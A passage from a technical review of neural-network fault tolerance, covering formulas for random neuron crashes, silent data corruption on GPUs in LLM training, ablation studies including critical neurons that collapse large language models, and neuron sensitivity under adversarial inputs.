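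The proof also rules out approximate answers by multiplying the output by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Real networks needn't have such large outputs. If the loss stays between −1 and 1, as the same paper assumes elsewhere, a tester can estimate the mean loss on a given input by simulating random crashes. About 74,000 runs are enough to get within 0.01 of the mean with 95% confidence, however large the network is. At 50 microseconds a run, that takes about four seconds.

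Simulation is much less useful for very rare events. To show with 95% confidence that a failure has a probability below one in a billion, a tester needs about three billion runs without a failure. A formula would avoid the need for these runs, and a designer could also use it during training.

### The Taylor expansion

El-Mhamdi and colleagues get their formula by treating a crash as a small change. Imagine a dial $\xi_i$ on neuron $i$ that turns its activation down from $y_i$ to $(1-\xi_i)\,y_i$. A crash turns the dial from 0 to 1. At the start of the turn, the network's output $y_L$ changes at the rate

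$$d_i = -\,y_i\,\frac{\partial y_L}{\partial y_i}.$$

The approximation uses this rate for the whole turn and adds up the effects of separate crashes. For a layer of $n$ neurons that each crash with probability $p$, the change in the output then has

$$\mathbb{E}\,\Delta \approx p \sum_{i=1}^{n} d_i, \qquad \mathrm{Var}\,\Delta \approx p \sum_{i=1}^{n} d_i^2.$$

Computing these takes about as long as running the network once.

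The omitted terms are of order $(p + 1/n)^2$ for the mean and $(p + 1/n)^3$ for the variance, multiplied by constants that depend on the output's curvature. They are small if failures are rare (the paper assumes $p$ is about $10^{-4}$ to $10^{-3}$), layers have at least about 100 neurons, and the constants don't grow with width.

The last condition comes from the continuous-limit assumption that a network approaches a continuous network as it gets wider, with neurons becoming points on a line and sums becoming integrals. Neighbouring neurons then compute nearly the same thing, and each has an influence proportional to $1/n$. A crash therefore changes the layer only slightly, even though it silences a neuron completely.

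### An average and a single neuron

Two tiny networks show how much the variance depends on spreading the work. Both have 100 neurons that all output 1, and each neuron crashes with probability 0.001. The first network outputs the average of all 100, and the second outputs the value of one neuron and ignores the rest. The mean change in the output is −0.001 in both. (The paper prints it with a plus sign for the second network.)

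In the averaging network, the variance is about $p/n = 10^{-5}$, so the standard deviation is about 0.003. In the other network, the variance is about $p$ and the standard deviation is about 0.03, however many unused neurons it has. About 9.5% of chips running the averaging network lose at least one neuron, and each lost neuron reduces the output by 0.01. Only 0.1% of chips running the other network are affected, but they lose their whole output.

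Chebyshev's inequality, which bounds the probability that a random quantity is far from its mean, turns the two formulas into a guarantee with $\delta = \mathrm{Var}\,\Delta/(\varepsilon - \mathbb{E}\,\Delta)^2$. Suppose the output must not fall by 0.05 or more. The guarantee is that the probability of such a fall is at most 0.4% for the averaging network and 42% for the other. These bounds are valid but very loose, since the true probabilities are about 7 in 100 million for the averaging network, where five neurons would have to crash, and 0.1% for the other.

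### Making a network more tolerant

El-Mhamdi and colleagues add a regulariser, or penalty, to the loss during training. It penalises $\sum_i (y_i\, \partial \mathcal{L}/\partial y_i)^2$, where $\mathcal{L}$ is the original loss. This sum is the variance formula applied to the loss and divided by $p$, so training with it favours networks in which no single neuron matters much. Further penalties keep the weights of neighbouring neurons similar and stop a few neurons from having much larger weights than the rest. On MNIST, the variance penalty made networks about as resilient as dropout did.

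They also use $R$ copies of a network and take the median of their outputs. The median exceeds the error limit only if at least half of the copies do. If each copy exceeds the limit with a probability below 1/3, the probability that the median exceeds it falls exponentially as $R$ grows.

The paper's supplement gives this probability as less than $(1/3)^{R/2}$, but that omits the number of ways to choose which copies fail. For 20 copies that each fail a third of the time, this formula gives 0.002%, while the correct figure is 9%. Reducing the probability to $10^{-5}$ takes about 150 copies, or 20 if each copy fails at most a tenth of the time. The copies must also fail independently, and the circuit that takes the median must not fail.

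### How well the theory fits

In the experiment on digit-reading networks trained with different dropout rates, the variance formula put only 3.6% of pairs of networks in the wrong order, compared with about 25% for the worst-case formula. Measuring the average error directly under simulated crashes got 5.6% wrong. The formula for the mean got 41% wrong, which is little better than guessing. Its poor result is not surprising, because El-Mhamdi and colleagues also prove that once training has converged, the mean increase in loss over the training data is close to zero for any network.

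They also compared three large image classifiers on a single image, giving every neuron a 1% chance of failing. The variance was about 15,000 times higher in MobileNet, which has narrow layers, than in VGG16, which has wide ones. The theory predicts a difference in this direction, but these networks also differ in many other ways.

Ordinary training does not always produce the smoothness the theory requires. In unregularised MNIST networks, each neuron's influence shrank too slowly as the layers grew wider. The smoothness penalty fixed this but reduced accuracy from 98% to 90%, which may well be a greater loss than the faults would cause. In one run of the full procedure, the first network already met the required error limit in tests, but the procedure kept changing the network because it was not smooth enough for the proof. The proof also requires limits on how sharply the output curves,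 and for hidden layers the paper supports these limits mainly with experiments.

The paper warns that the Taylor approximation fails for ReLU, which has a sharp corner at 0. A ReLU neuron whose sum is just below 0 has a slope of 0, so the formula predicts that a small change upstream will have no effect on it, even though a crash upstream may switch it on. The supplement argues that few neurons are close enough to the corner for this to matter. The formula may therefore be a good estimate for ReLU networks, but it can't guarantee that they are robust.

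A slower method crashes each neuron in turn and uses the actual change in the output in place of $d_i$, which takes $n$ runs. El-Mhamdi and colleagues found this more accurate than using slopes on networks that predicted house prices. With 100 neurons and $p = 0.001$, only about 0.5% of chips lose two or more, so testing single crashes covers nearly every case. When El-Mhamdi and colleagues made groups of layers fail together in a random four-layer network, the mean and variance of the error were within a few percent of the sums for the separate groups. Premise 3 therefore seems roughly true for rare, independent crashes.

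### Faults in large models

Large language models run on GPUs, which have no separate circuit for each neuron. Operators worry about silent data corruption, in which hardware computes a wrong result without reporting an error. According to Meta (2025), the industry had once reduced random bit flips to one fault per million devices. ZenML's *LLMOps database*, which summarises Meta's account, puts silent corruption in newer chips at about one fault per thousand devices. This matches the upper end of the range for $p$, but it is a rate per device, and each device computes a huge number of neurons.

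The best field data come from ByteDance. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports 18 incidents of silent corruption and 13 faulty GPUs in 35 million GPU-hours of training. At that rate, a cluster of 10,000 GPUs would have an incident about every eight days. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) quotes figures from Meta that also work out at one incident every eight days, but on 16,000 GPUs.

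Natural faults are too rare to reveal much about their effects on a model, so researchers flip bits on purpose. Chai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors*, flipped bits in the registers that GPU instructions use. Huang, Di and Li (2026), in *Not All Errors Are Equal*, flipped them in activations and weights. *Rotated Robustness* (2026) reports random flips in weights stored as 8-bit integers.

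| Study | Models | Fault | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chai and colleagues | Six, with 124 million to 3.2 billion parameters | One bit in an instruction's register | 21.7% of runs crashed or gave different text |
| Chai and colleagues | The same six | Eight such bits | 85.6% of runs crashed or gave different text |
| Huang and colleagues | Three, with 3.8 to 8.5 billion parameters | One bit in an activation or weight | Average accuracy on a task fell by up to 5 points |
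| *Rotated Robustness* | One, with 125 million parameters | 0.03% of all weight bits | 5.2% of 500 trials ruined the model |

If eight faults each had an independent 21.7% chance of disrupting a run, 85.9% of runs would be disrupted, which is almost exactly what Chai and colleagues measured. So these faults hardly mask or reinforce one another, at least when they are placed at random.

Bit flips vary widely in severity. In 32-bit numbers, flipping the highest bit of the exponent silently changed the text in about 24% of runs on GPT-2 and Llama 3.2, while flips in lower bits rarely did so in much more than 1%. One flip turned a value of about 0.2 into $6.8 \times 10^{37}$. Most trials in *Rotated Robustness* left the model close to normal, although each must have flipped many thousands of bits, and a single bit caused some of the disastrous failures.

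A neuron that outputs $10^{37}$ has suffered a Byzantine failure, and the mean and variance formulas cover only crashes.

### What the faults strike

A flipped bit can damage a single neuron. A fault in an activation affects one pass through the model, while a fault in a weight lasts until someone reloads the weights. When Huang and colleagues injected faults as the model processed its prompt, average accuracy on a programming test fell from 42.4% to 40.2% with activation faults and to 38.2% with weight faults.

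However, faults in neurons were among the least harmful. Huang and colleagues injected faults into different steps of the computation in the last block of each model, and tested the models on yes-or-no reading questions. Faults in the step that computes the MLP neurons' weighted sums did the least harm. Faults in the next step, which combines the neurons into the token's vector, did the most, and cut the accuracy of Microsoft's Phi model from 84% to 77%. This is probably because a wrong neuron is only one of thousands of terms in the later sums, whereas an error made after the summing goes straight into the vector.

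Other faults do not occur in any neuron. Chai and colleagues traced 11% of silent errors to wrong memory addresses, which also caused most of the crashes. Zheng and colleagues describe a GPU that miscounted the tokens it should send to each part of a model, and the program stopped with an error that looked like a software bug.

Zheng and colleagues studied 23 defective GPUs and ruled out memory faults, because error-correcting codes protect the memory. The faults were in the arithmetic circuits, and units for complex mathematical functions failed more often than the tensor cores that multiply matrices. Some GPUs gave a wrong result every time they repeated the computation that had exposed the fault, and others did so once in 100 million attempts. About 40% of the faults appeared around a year after installation, which suggests that they were caused by wear.

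These faults are not independent. Every silent fault Lei and colleagues found was permanent and recurred on the same device, though only on some runs and for some input values. One GPU that should have computed $-8.58 \times 10^{20}$ sometimes returned a number near zero, a large number with the wrong sign, or infinity. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) simulated faults in a GPU's logic gates and also found that errors were structured rather than independent. Single-bit flips were a minority of them.

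Each circuit in a GPU computes parts of many neurons in turn, so a defective one can damage all of them in similar ways. Taking the median of 20 copies would not help much if all 20 ran on the same faulty GPU. Premise 4 therefore fits GPUs poorly. It is more plausible for neuromorphic chips, but El-Mhamdi and colleagues took the failure rates and the independence of failures from surveys of such hardware rather than measuring them.

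A fault during training can have effects that outlast the faulty computation, because the wrong result changes the weights. Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, trained models on faulty machines that a cloud provider had withdrawn from service. The loss stayed close to that on healthy machines, but the weights drifted towards a different solution. Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, saw sudden jumps in the loss in models of up to 1.3 billion parameters. Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TrainSDC*, found that the faults with lasting effects on the forward pass occurred in the part of attention that determines which tokens to draw on.

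The defences in these studies mostly check computations rather than individual neurons. Altenbernd and colleagues repeat the latest training step when an update looks suspicious. ByteDance's system runs checks that need little compute on matrix multiplications and attention, then repeats any doubtful calculation while the GPU would otherwise be idle. The system slowed training by 0.86%.

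## Removing neurons to see which ones matter

The formulas for random failures build on the effect of one crash at a time, and the most direct way to measure that effect is to crash a neuron. Ablation means switching off a neuron, or fixing its activation, to see what changes. It requires no limits on weights or slopes, so it works on any network that an experimenter can run and modify. Experimenters have often found that a trained network can lose many randomly chosen neurons and hardly get worse. They have also found language models that stop producing words when three or four well-chosen units are removed.

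### Single and cumulative ablation

In single ablation, the experimenter removes one neuron, measures the network's accuracy, and puts the neuron back before removing the next. In cumulative ablation, the removed neurons stay out, and the experimenter plots accuracy against the number removed. The curve starts at the intact network's accuracy and ends at the accuracy of guessing. Its shape in between depends on the order of removal, so experimenters either average over several random orders or remove the neurons in order of some score to test whether the score identifies the important ones.

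The experimenter must also choose a value for the removed neuron. Setting it to 0 reproduces a crash failure, but the neuron may never output 0 in normal use. For example, a neuron might output 5 on half of all images and 5.2 on the other half, and feed the next layer through a weight of 1. It carries very little information, yet setting it to 0 shifts the next layer's sums by about 5. Setting it to its mean of 5.1 shifts them by only 0.1. Zero is the right choice for predicting what a dead circuit will do to a chip, but the mean is often better for finding out whether the network uses what the neuron detects.

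Fixing channels at their mean activations can do significantly more damage than setting them to 0, as Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) found in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*. They tested convolutional networks that sort the small photographs of the CIFAR-10 collection into ten classes. One possible reason for the extra damage is that a ReLU outputs 0 for many inputs, which makes 0 a more ordinary value for it than the mean.

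### Networks that memorise are more fragile

Morcos and colleagues wanted to know why some networks do well on new examples while others only memorise their training data. They trained three kinds of image classifier, from a small network for handwritten digits to a 50-layer one for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. For some networks they first shuffled part of the labels, so that a picture of a dog might be labelled "ship". A network can learn shuffled labels only by memorising them.

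They then removed neurons (whole channels in the convolutional networks) in random order and measured accuracy on the training data. Accuracy fell much faster in the networks that had memorised shuffled labels. Their explanation is that memorising takes up more of a network's capacity, so a random removal is more likely to affect a part the network uses.

The link also appeared in networks trained on correct labels. Morcos and colleagues trained 200 networks of identical design on CIFAR-10, and the five that did best on new images tolerated ablation better than the five that did worst. They also trained 192 networks with varied training settings and compared the area under each ablation curve with accuracy on new images. The Spearman correlation was 0.914, on a scale from −1 (opposite rankings) through 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical rankings). So, at least in small image networks, those that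 tolerate losing neurons better also tend to do better on new images.

Dropout protected networks against neuron removal less than one might expect. Networks that had memorised random labels with dropout kept their accuracy until the share of neurons removed exceeded the share dropped in training, then soon lost it. Such a network can copy its information to just enough neurons to withstand the dropout used in training. Batch normalisation, which rescales each channel's activations during training, consistently made networks more tolerant of neuron removal.

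### The dispute over selective neurons

Some neurons respond strongly to one class of image and weakly to all others, and it is natural to assume that a network depends on them. Morcos and colleagues tested this with a selectivity index borrowed from neuroscience,

$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{-\max}},$$

where $\mu_{\max}$ is the neuron's mean activation for its favourite class and $\mu_{-\max}$ its mean activation for all the others. A neuron that averages 0.9 on cats and 0.1 on everything else scores 0.8.

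Morcos and colleagues removed each neuron in turn and compared its selectivity with the resulting increase in the loss. In the digit network the Spearman correlation was 0.095, so selectivity barely predicted a neuron's importance. Among the CIFAR-10 channels it was −0.428, so the more selective channels tended to be less important. The early layers produced most of this negative correlation, and later layers showed no relationship. The researchers concluded that methods for understanding networks through their most selective neurons may be misleading.

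*Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory* (Amjad, Liu and Geiger, 2018) objects to comparing neurons from different layers. Neurons in early layers detect general features and are not very selective, but all later layers depend on them. Neurons in late layers are more selective, but many of them duplicate one another. Suppose two early neurons have selectivities of 0.1 and 0.2, and removing them lowers accuracy by 5 and 6 points, respectively. Two late neurons have selectivities of 0.7 and 0.8, and removing them lowers accuracy by 1 and 2 points. Within each layer the more selective neuron matters more, but across all four neurons the correlation between selectivity and importance is strongly negative. Statisticians call such a reversal Simpson's paradox.

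Amjad and colleagues found this pattern in fully connected ReLU networks, averaging results over dozens of networks for each setting. They ranked neurons by how much their activations revealed about the class, then removed them cumulatively. They got much the same result as Morcos and colleagues when they pooled the layers, but when they took one layer at a time, removing the most informative neurons generally did more harm than removing random ones.

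This doesn't fully explain the earlier result, because Morcos and colleagues also looked at each layer separately and still found no positive relationship in their convolutional networks. Those networks used batch normalisation, and Amjad and colleagues found that the link between information and importance was weak in networks trained with it. Whether selective neurons matter may therefore depend on how the network was built and trained.

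Overall accuracy can also conceal damage to one class. This matters for safety, because a driving system that stopped detecting cyclists could still score well on average. Amjad and colleagues describe a study in which another team removed ten channels from one layer of the image classifier AlexNet, choosing those most informative about a particular type of scene. The network's ability to detect that scene dropped by more than 40% on average, though its accuracy across all scenes changed little. Barrett, Morcos and Macke (2018), in *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks*, report a correlation with a magnitude of about 0.22 between a neuron's selectivity and the largest loss in any one class when that neuron was removed. Some highly selective neurons were critical for a class, but many were unimportant.

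Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, approached the question from the other side. Ablation reveals what happens when a finished network loses a neuron, but it can't reveal whether the network needed to learn selective neurons in the first place. They therefore trained networks to be more or less selective, using the loss

$$\text{loss} = \text{classification loss} - \alpha\,\mu_{SI},$$

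where $\mu_{SI}$ is the average selectivity of the channels. A negative $\alpha$ makes selectivity costly and a positive $\alpha$ rewards it.

Discouraging selectivity did little harm to accuracy. In a ResNet-18 trained on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, mean selectivity fell from 0.35 to 0.22 and accuracy rose from 51.6% to 53.6%. A smaller network on CIFAR-10 lost about two percentage points of accuracy when its selectivity fell to a twentieth of the usual level. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy at every strength tested, and at the highest strength the ResNet-18 reached only about 25%. Leavitt and Morcos also checked whether the low-selectivity networks still had selective signals in combinations of channels, and found that the combinations had become less selective too.

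Their results come only from image classifiers, but they undermine a shortcut that would have been useful for analysing robustness, which is to judge how much removing a neuron would harm the network from what the neuron responds to. In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) warn more generally against assuming that one neuron's behaviour represents the network's.

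### When either of two neurons is enough

Removing one neuron at a time can also give the wrong answer about which neurons matter. Suppose two neurons, A and B, both output 1 when an image shows a dog and 0 when it doesn't, and the network reports a dog if their sum is at least 0.5. Removing either neuron changes no answers, because the other still outputs 1 for every dog. Testing them separately would therefore suggest that neither matters, even though the network never reports a dog when both are removed.

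Amjad and colleagues also describe the opposite case, in which two neurons are uninformative separately but determine the class together. The right answer is "yes" when exactly one of them fires and "no" otherwise. If each neuron fires half the time, independently of the other, the accuracies are as follows.

| Removed | Either neuron is enough | Exactly one must fire |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 100% | 100% |
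| A | 100% | 50% |
| B | 100% | 50% |
| Both | 50% | 50% |

Adding up the separate losses predicts a joint loss of 0 points in the first network and 100 points in the second, but the true loss is 50 points in both.

In the first network, each removal lowers the sum by exactly 1 whenever there is a dog, so the effects on the sum add up. The threshold keeps the first loss from affecting accuracy. El Mhamdi and Guerraoui's bound avoids this problem because it adds up changes in the output rather than in accuracy.

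Real layers contain a lot of this duplication. In one of Amjad and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks, the 100 most informative neurons in a layer of 500 were enough for full accuracy. But they had to remove about 250 neurons to disable the network, so it also worked without the best 100.

Language models can also compensate for a loss as it happens, which researchers call self-repair. The remaining parts respond differently because of the damage, whereas duplicates were already active before it. One cause is the rescaling in layer normalisation. Suppose one component writes 3 into a vector and another writes 4 into a different coordinate, and both support the same answer. The vector has length 5, so rescaling it to length 1 gives 0.6 and 0.8, which add up to 1.4. Without the first component, the 4 is rescaled to 1, so the total falls by only 0.4, although the missing component supplied 0.6. A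 single ablation would therefore understate its contribution by a third, even though no other component changed what it wrote.

### Lesions in a microprocessor

Neuroscientists have long inferred what a part of the brain does from the effects of damage to it. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tried this approach on a classic microprocessor, which engineers already understand at every level. They simulated the chip, removed one transistor at a time, and checked whether the chip could still start each of three video games. Some removals stopped all three games, some stopped none, and some stopped only one.

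No transistor is dedicated to a particular game, though someone who knew nothing about chips might conclude that the last group included transistors for Donkey Kong. A transistor in that group may belong to a circuit, such as one for adding numbers, that only one of the three games needs in order to start. The experiment correctly identifies which parts a game needs but reveals almost nothing about what those parts do.

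For robustness, it may be enough to know which parts matter. An engineer who only wants the game to run can protect the transistors whose loss stops it, without knowing what any of them computes. But the result holds only for the games tested. A transistor that none of the three games needs may be essential to a fourth, just as a neuron that seems useless on a thousand test images may matter on the next one.

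### A few units that can disable a language model

In *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025) looked for small sets of critical neurons whose joint removal destroys most of a model's ability. They tested 21 language models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. Testing every possible set was infeasible, so they ranked the neurons and then removed them in order.

For the ranking, they added random noise to the numbers that represent the input text and measured how far each neuron's activation moved. The score of neuron $s$ is

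$$\text{Imp}(s) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} \big|A_s - \tilde A_{i,s}\big|,$$

where $A_s$ is its activation on the clean text and $\tilde A_{i,s}$ its activation on the $i$-th noisy version. They used $K = 100$ noisy versions of a single 30-token sentence. Then they set the top neuron to 0, then the top two, and so on, until the model's perplexity had risen at least tenfold.

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means that, on average, the model does as well as if it were choosing evenly among 10 possible next tokens. A model that gave every token in its vocabulary equal probability would score the size of the vocabulary, typically 100,000 or more. A score above that means the model gives high probability to wrong tokens.

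Removing between 3 and 45 neurons was enough to severely degrade every model. Removing three raised the perplexity of the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on Wikipedia text from about 10 to 22,400, a little over three orders of magnitude. In the abstract, Qin and colleagues report an increase of up to 20 orders of magnitude for a model of this size, but their results show that increase only in Gemma-7B, a much smaller model. The three largest models that they tested further scored zero on all seven additional tests, including multiple-choice tests on which guessing would earn 10% or 25%, because they no longer produced anything that counted as an answer. Llama-3.3-70B responded to simple questions with rows of backslashes.

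The choice of sentence hardly mattered. With 16 texts in five languages, Qin and colleagues found three critical neurons every time in one 70-billion-parameter model, and they report that these were the same three. Removing the neurons critical to Llama-3.3-70B also disabled two earlier Llama models of the same size. However, these counts are only upper limits on the smallest number of neurons whose removal would disable a model. The search always removes every neuron above a certain rank, so a set of 45 may include many that could be removed without harm.

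For two small Llama models, Qin and colleagues removed every possible combination of the four critical neurons and found that perplexity rose suddenly.

| Critical neurons removed | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9 | 13.5 |
| Any one | 18.1 to 18.5 | 13.4 to 13.7 |
| Any two | 19.0 to 19.7 | 13.9 to 14.2 |
| Any three | 22.7 to 24.9 | 15.4 to 30.2 |
| All four | 1,585,571 | 386,563 |

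The logarithm of perplexity is the model's average loss per token, so one can predict the joint effect by adding the four separate increases in loss. For the 1B model, the predicted perplexity is 19.6, but the actual perplexity is about 1.6 million.

The four neurons in the table seem to behave like the two in the dog example. Any one of them is nearly enough, and the model fails only when all four are removed. Qin and colleagues suggest that the neurons form a tightly coupled circuit in which each depends on the others, but if that were the whole explanation, removing one should have disabled the rest.

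They also turned the critical neurons down gradually. In Llama-3.3-70B, halving the activations of all seven raised perplexity only from 5.5 to 6.1. At 30% of normal strength, perplexity was 2,194, and at zero it was 3.9 million. El-Mhamdi and colleagues' formula for random failures would not predict this jump, because it relies on the initial rate of change, which is close to zero here. Ranking neurons by gradient, which also measures this initial rate, failed to find the critical ones. Removing the top 1,000 did only limited damage.

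Reversing the sign of the seven activations gave a perplexity of only 26. A worst-case bound would allow twice as much damage as setting them to zero, but the actual damage was far smaller. The model's performance seems to depend on these activations being large in magnitude, and much less on their sign.

### What the experimenters removed

Qin and colleagues define a neuron only by its layer and its position in that layer, and they count over 1.1 billion neurons in the 72-billion-parameter model. If a neuron is a hidden unit of an MLP layer, Qwen2.5-72B has only about 2.4 million, with 29,568 in each of its 80 layers.

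Most of the critical "neurons" are outputs of the down-projection, not hidden units. In a gated MLP, the down-projection is the set of weights that combines all the hidden units into the vector that the layer adds to the token. Each output is one coordinate of that vector. Setting an output to 0 stops every hidden unit in the layer from contributing to that coordinate, whereas a crashed hidden unit no longer contributes to any of them. Huang and colleagues also found, in the bit-flip experiments described earlier, that errors in the down-projection did the most harm.

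Qin and colleagues separately set one of the two sums in a gated neuron, $g$ or $u$, to 0 for the highest-ranked units. Either change makes the unit's output 0, because $\sigma(0) = 0$ for the activation functions in these models. Removing ten units raised the perplexity of Llama-3.2-1B from 18 to 74 and that of the 3B model from 13 to 17. Removing a thousand raised them to 307 and 498. Qin and colleagues call this mild, but both models' perplexity rose more than tenfold, which they treat elsewhere as the sign of a collapse.

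In other models, removing a few true neurons can be enough to stop the model producing text. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core*, studied two models that describe images in words, each with about seven billion parameters. They ranked units by a mixture of how active they were and how strongly the loss responded to them. In LLaVA-1.5, setting $g$ to 0 in five of the language part's 352,256 hidden units raised the perplexity from about 2 to between 7,000 and 10,000, and the model produced no text. The same five units had this effect for all ten kinds of object tested, from dogs to pencil boxes. Three were in the second layer and two in the second-last. Removing four outputs of the down-projection had a similar effect.

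The other model, InstructBLIP, needed at least 1,000 removals and in one case 14,400. Lu and colleagues take this as a sign that it is more robust than LLaVA, but they ranked LLaVA's units by activation alone and InstructBLIP's by activation multiplied by gradient. In Qin and colleagues' experiments, the gradient was a poor guide to critical neurons. InstructBLIP may therefore have a small critical set that the search missed, and Lu and colleagues acknowledge that their method isn't guaranteed to find the smallest one.

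The image-processing parts of the models failed differently. In LLaVA, Lu and colleagues had to remove 17% to 30% of the units in the image encoder before the descriptions stopped matching the pictures, and even then the model wrote fluent text. In the language part, removing as many random units as there were critical ones had a negligible effect.

### Super weights and high weights

The weak points may be smaller than a neuron. Earlier work by Mengxia Yu and others describes "super weights", single weights in the down-projection whose removal can do catastrophic damage. Qin and colleagues argue that their own effect is different because it requires several units to fail together. Their table supports this for the two small Llama models. Removing one output of the down-projection removes every weight that feeds it, and no single removal did much harm, so a single super weight among those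 connections is unlikely to explain the collapse.

Large weights in general are a less reliable sign of importance. Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Are the High-Weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?*, call each weight a "weight-level neuron", so their results concern connections rather than hidden units. They ranked the weights of three image classifiers by size, and again by how much accuracy fell when they set each one to 0. At most about 25% of the weights in the top tenth of one ranking were also in the top tenth of the other. The overlap would be about 10% if size and importance were unrelated, so size is a weak sign of importance.

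Even this figure is uncertain for the larger networks. Chen and colleagues ranked the roughly 12 million weights of ResNet-18 by accuracy on 6,000 images, which allows only 6,001 possible scores. Most weights must therefore be tied or separated only by noise. Chen and colleagues say the ranking is most reliable in LeNet, the smallest of the three networks.

Disturbing many large weights at once produced clearer results. Adding the same small amount to each of the largest 10% of ResNet-18's weights lowered its accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 45 points, compared with 6 points for a random 10%. Multiplying the largest weights by a constant lowered accuracy further, partly because multiplication changes large weights by larger amounts.

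In a final experiment, Chen and colleagues set groups of weights to 0, kept them there, and trained the rest of the network for 20 more passes through the data. On CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 recovered from losing any tenth of their weights except the tenth with the largest weights. Losing that tenth left them at about 10% accuracy, no better than guessing. Chen and colleagues then divided it into narrower bands and traced the lasting damage to one around the top 0.1%. The networks recovered almost completely from losing the other bands. They give no error estimates, and losing so many large weights may simply leave too little capacity to relearn the task.

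This partly supports the assumption behind the worst-case bounds, that the largest weight in each layer is the most likely point of failure. Some of the largest weights do seem irreplaceable, but size is a poor way to rank the rest. Size works better for whole channels. According to Barrett and colleagues, the sum of a channel's absolute weights is among the best known signals of its importance.

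### Rare faults and chosen targets

The worst-case bounds hold however the neurons interact, but these experiments show that premise 3 can't be taken to mean that adding up neurons' separately measured effects predicts their combined effect. For the four critical units of Llama-3.2-1B, that prediction was wrong by a factor of about 80,000.

Such a model can still be very tolerant of random faults. If each unit fails independently with probability 0.001, as in the earlier examples, all four critical units fail together in about one chip in a trillion, and losing one or two of them barely matters. A formula based on single crashes would give these units almost no importance, which is nearly right for faults of this kind.

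Averaging over random removals can also hide a few cases of severe damage. When Qin and colleagues masked 1,000 random units in one part of the MLP layers of Llama-3.2-1B, the perplexity averaged 113 over 100 trials, with a standard deviation of 191. Perplexity can't be negative, so a spread this wide means some trials did far more damage than most.

GPU faults often aren't independent, though, so one defective circuit could damage several critical units at once. An attacker who can change the model would target those units. Finding the four units in Llama-3.2-1B took little more than 100 runs of the model on one sentence.

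## How single neurons react to perturbed inputs

Many attackers can't change a model's weights but can choose its inputs. Neuron-level analysis helps against them only if the harmful changes those inputs cause are concentrated in neurons that an analyst can identify, as premise 4 requires. Researchers have looked for such neurons by measuring "neuron sensitivity", but they use this term for two quantities, and a neuron can score high on one and very low on the other. Networks trained to have less sensitive neurons withstand standard attacks better, though some of these gains proved illusory under stronger attacks.

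### Two measures with one name

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks with Neuron Sensitivity*, measure how far a neuron's activation moves between a clean image and an adversarial version of it. Their neurons are channels. For $N$ pairs of a clean image $x_i$ and its adversarial version $x_i'$, the sensitivity of channel $m$ is

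$$\sigma(m) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{1}{d}\,\big\|F_m(x_i) - F_m(x_i')\big\|_1,$$

where $F_m(x)$ is the channel's grid of activations, $d$ is the number of activations in the grid, and $\|\cdot\|_1$ is the sum of absolute values. If a channel has four activations and an attack changes two of them by 1, its sensitivity on that image is 0.5.

Suri and Evans (2020), in *One Neuron to Fool Them All*, leave the input alone and ask how far a neuron's output would have to move to change the network's decision:

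$$\Delta(i,x) = \min\{\,|\delta| : D^i_\delta(x) \neq D(x)\,\}.$$

Here $D(x)$ is the class that the network chooses, and $D^i_\delta(x)$ is the class it chooses with $\delta$ added to the output of neuron $i$. This quantity is a safety margin, so a small value means that the neuron is sensitive. Zhang and colleagues instead measure movement, which is large for a sensitive neuron.

The margin has a simple formula for neurons in the last hidden layer, because the class scores are weighted sums of their activations. Suppose the network prefers class $y$ to a rival class $k$, with scores $s_y$ and $s_k$, and the neuron feeds these scores through weights $w_y$ and $w_k$. Adding $\delta$ to the neuron's output reduces the gap between the scores by $\delta(w_k - w_y)$. The gap closes when

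$$\delta = \frac{s_y - s_k}{w_k - w_y}.$$

With a score gap of 2 and a weight difference of 0.5, the neuron's activation must rise by 4. If there are several rivals, the margin is the smallest such change. A negative $\delta$ means the activation must fall, which may be impossible. For example, a ReLU activation of 1 can't fall by 4.

Two neurons in the same network, again with a score gap of 2, show how far the measures can disagree.

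| | Movement under attack | Weight difference | Margin | Reduction in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron A | 3 | 0.01 | 200 | 0.03 |
| Neuron B | 0.1 | 2 | 1 | 0.2 |

A moves thirty times as far as B, but B does more to change the decision. An analyst therefore needs both measures. If $a_i$ and $a_i'$ are neuron $i$'s activations on the clean and the changed input, and $\delta_i$ is the change that would close the gap by itself, the rival class overtakes when

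$$\sum_i \frac{a_i' - a_i}{\delta_i} > 1.$$

Each term is the share of the gap that one neuron closes, which is 1.5% for A and 10% for B.

In practice, too, activations can move a lot without much effect on the output. Vargas and Su (2020), in *Understanding the One-pixel Attack*, changed a single pixel in CIFAR-10 images and mapped how far the activations moved in each layer of a ResNet. On one image, the change spread strongly through the network, but the network's confidence in the right answer fell only from 100% to 99%. The average movement was about the same in successful and failed attacks. This is a problem for any robustness score based on movement alone, including the one in *NCCR* (Pu, Song and Wang, 2025), which tracks changes in the outputs of selected neurons.

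### What adversarial training changes

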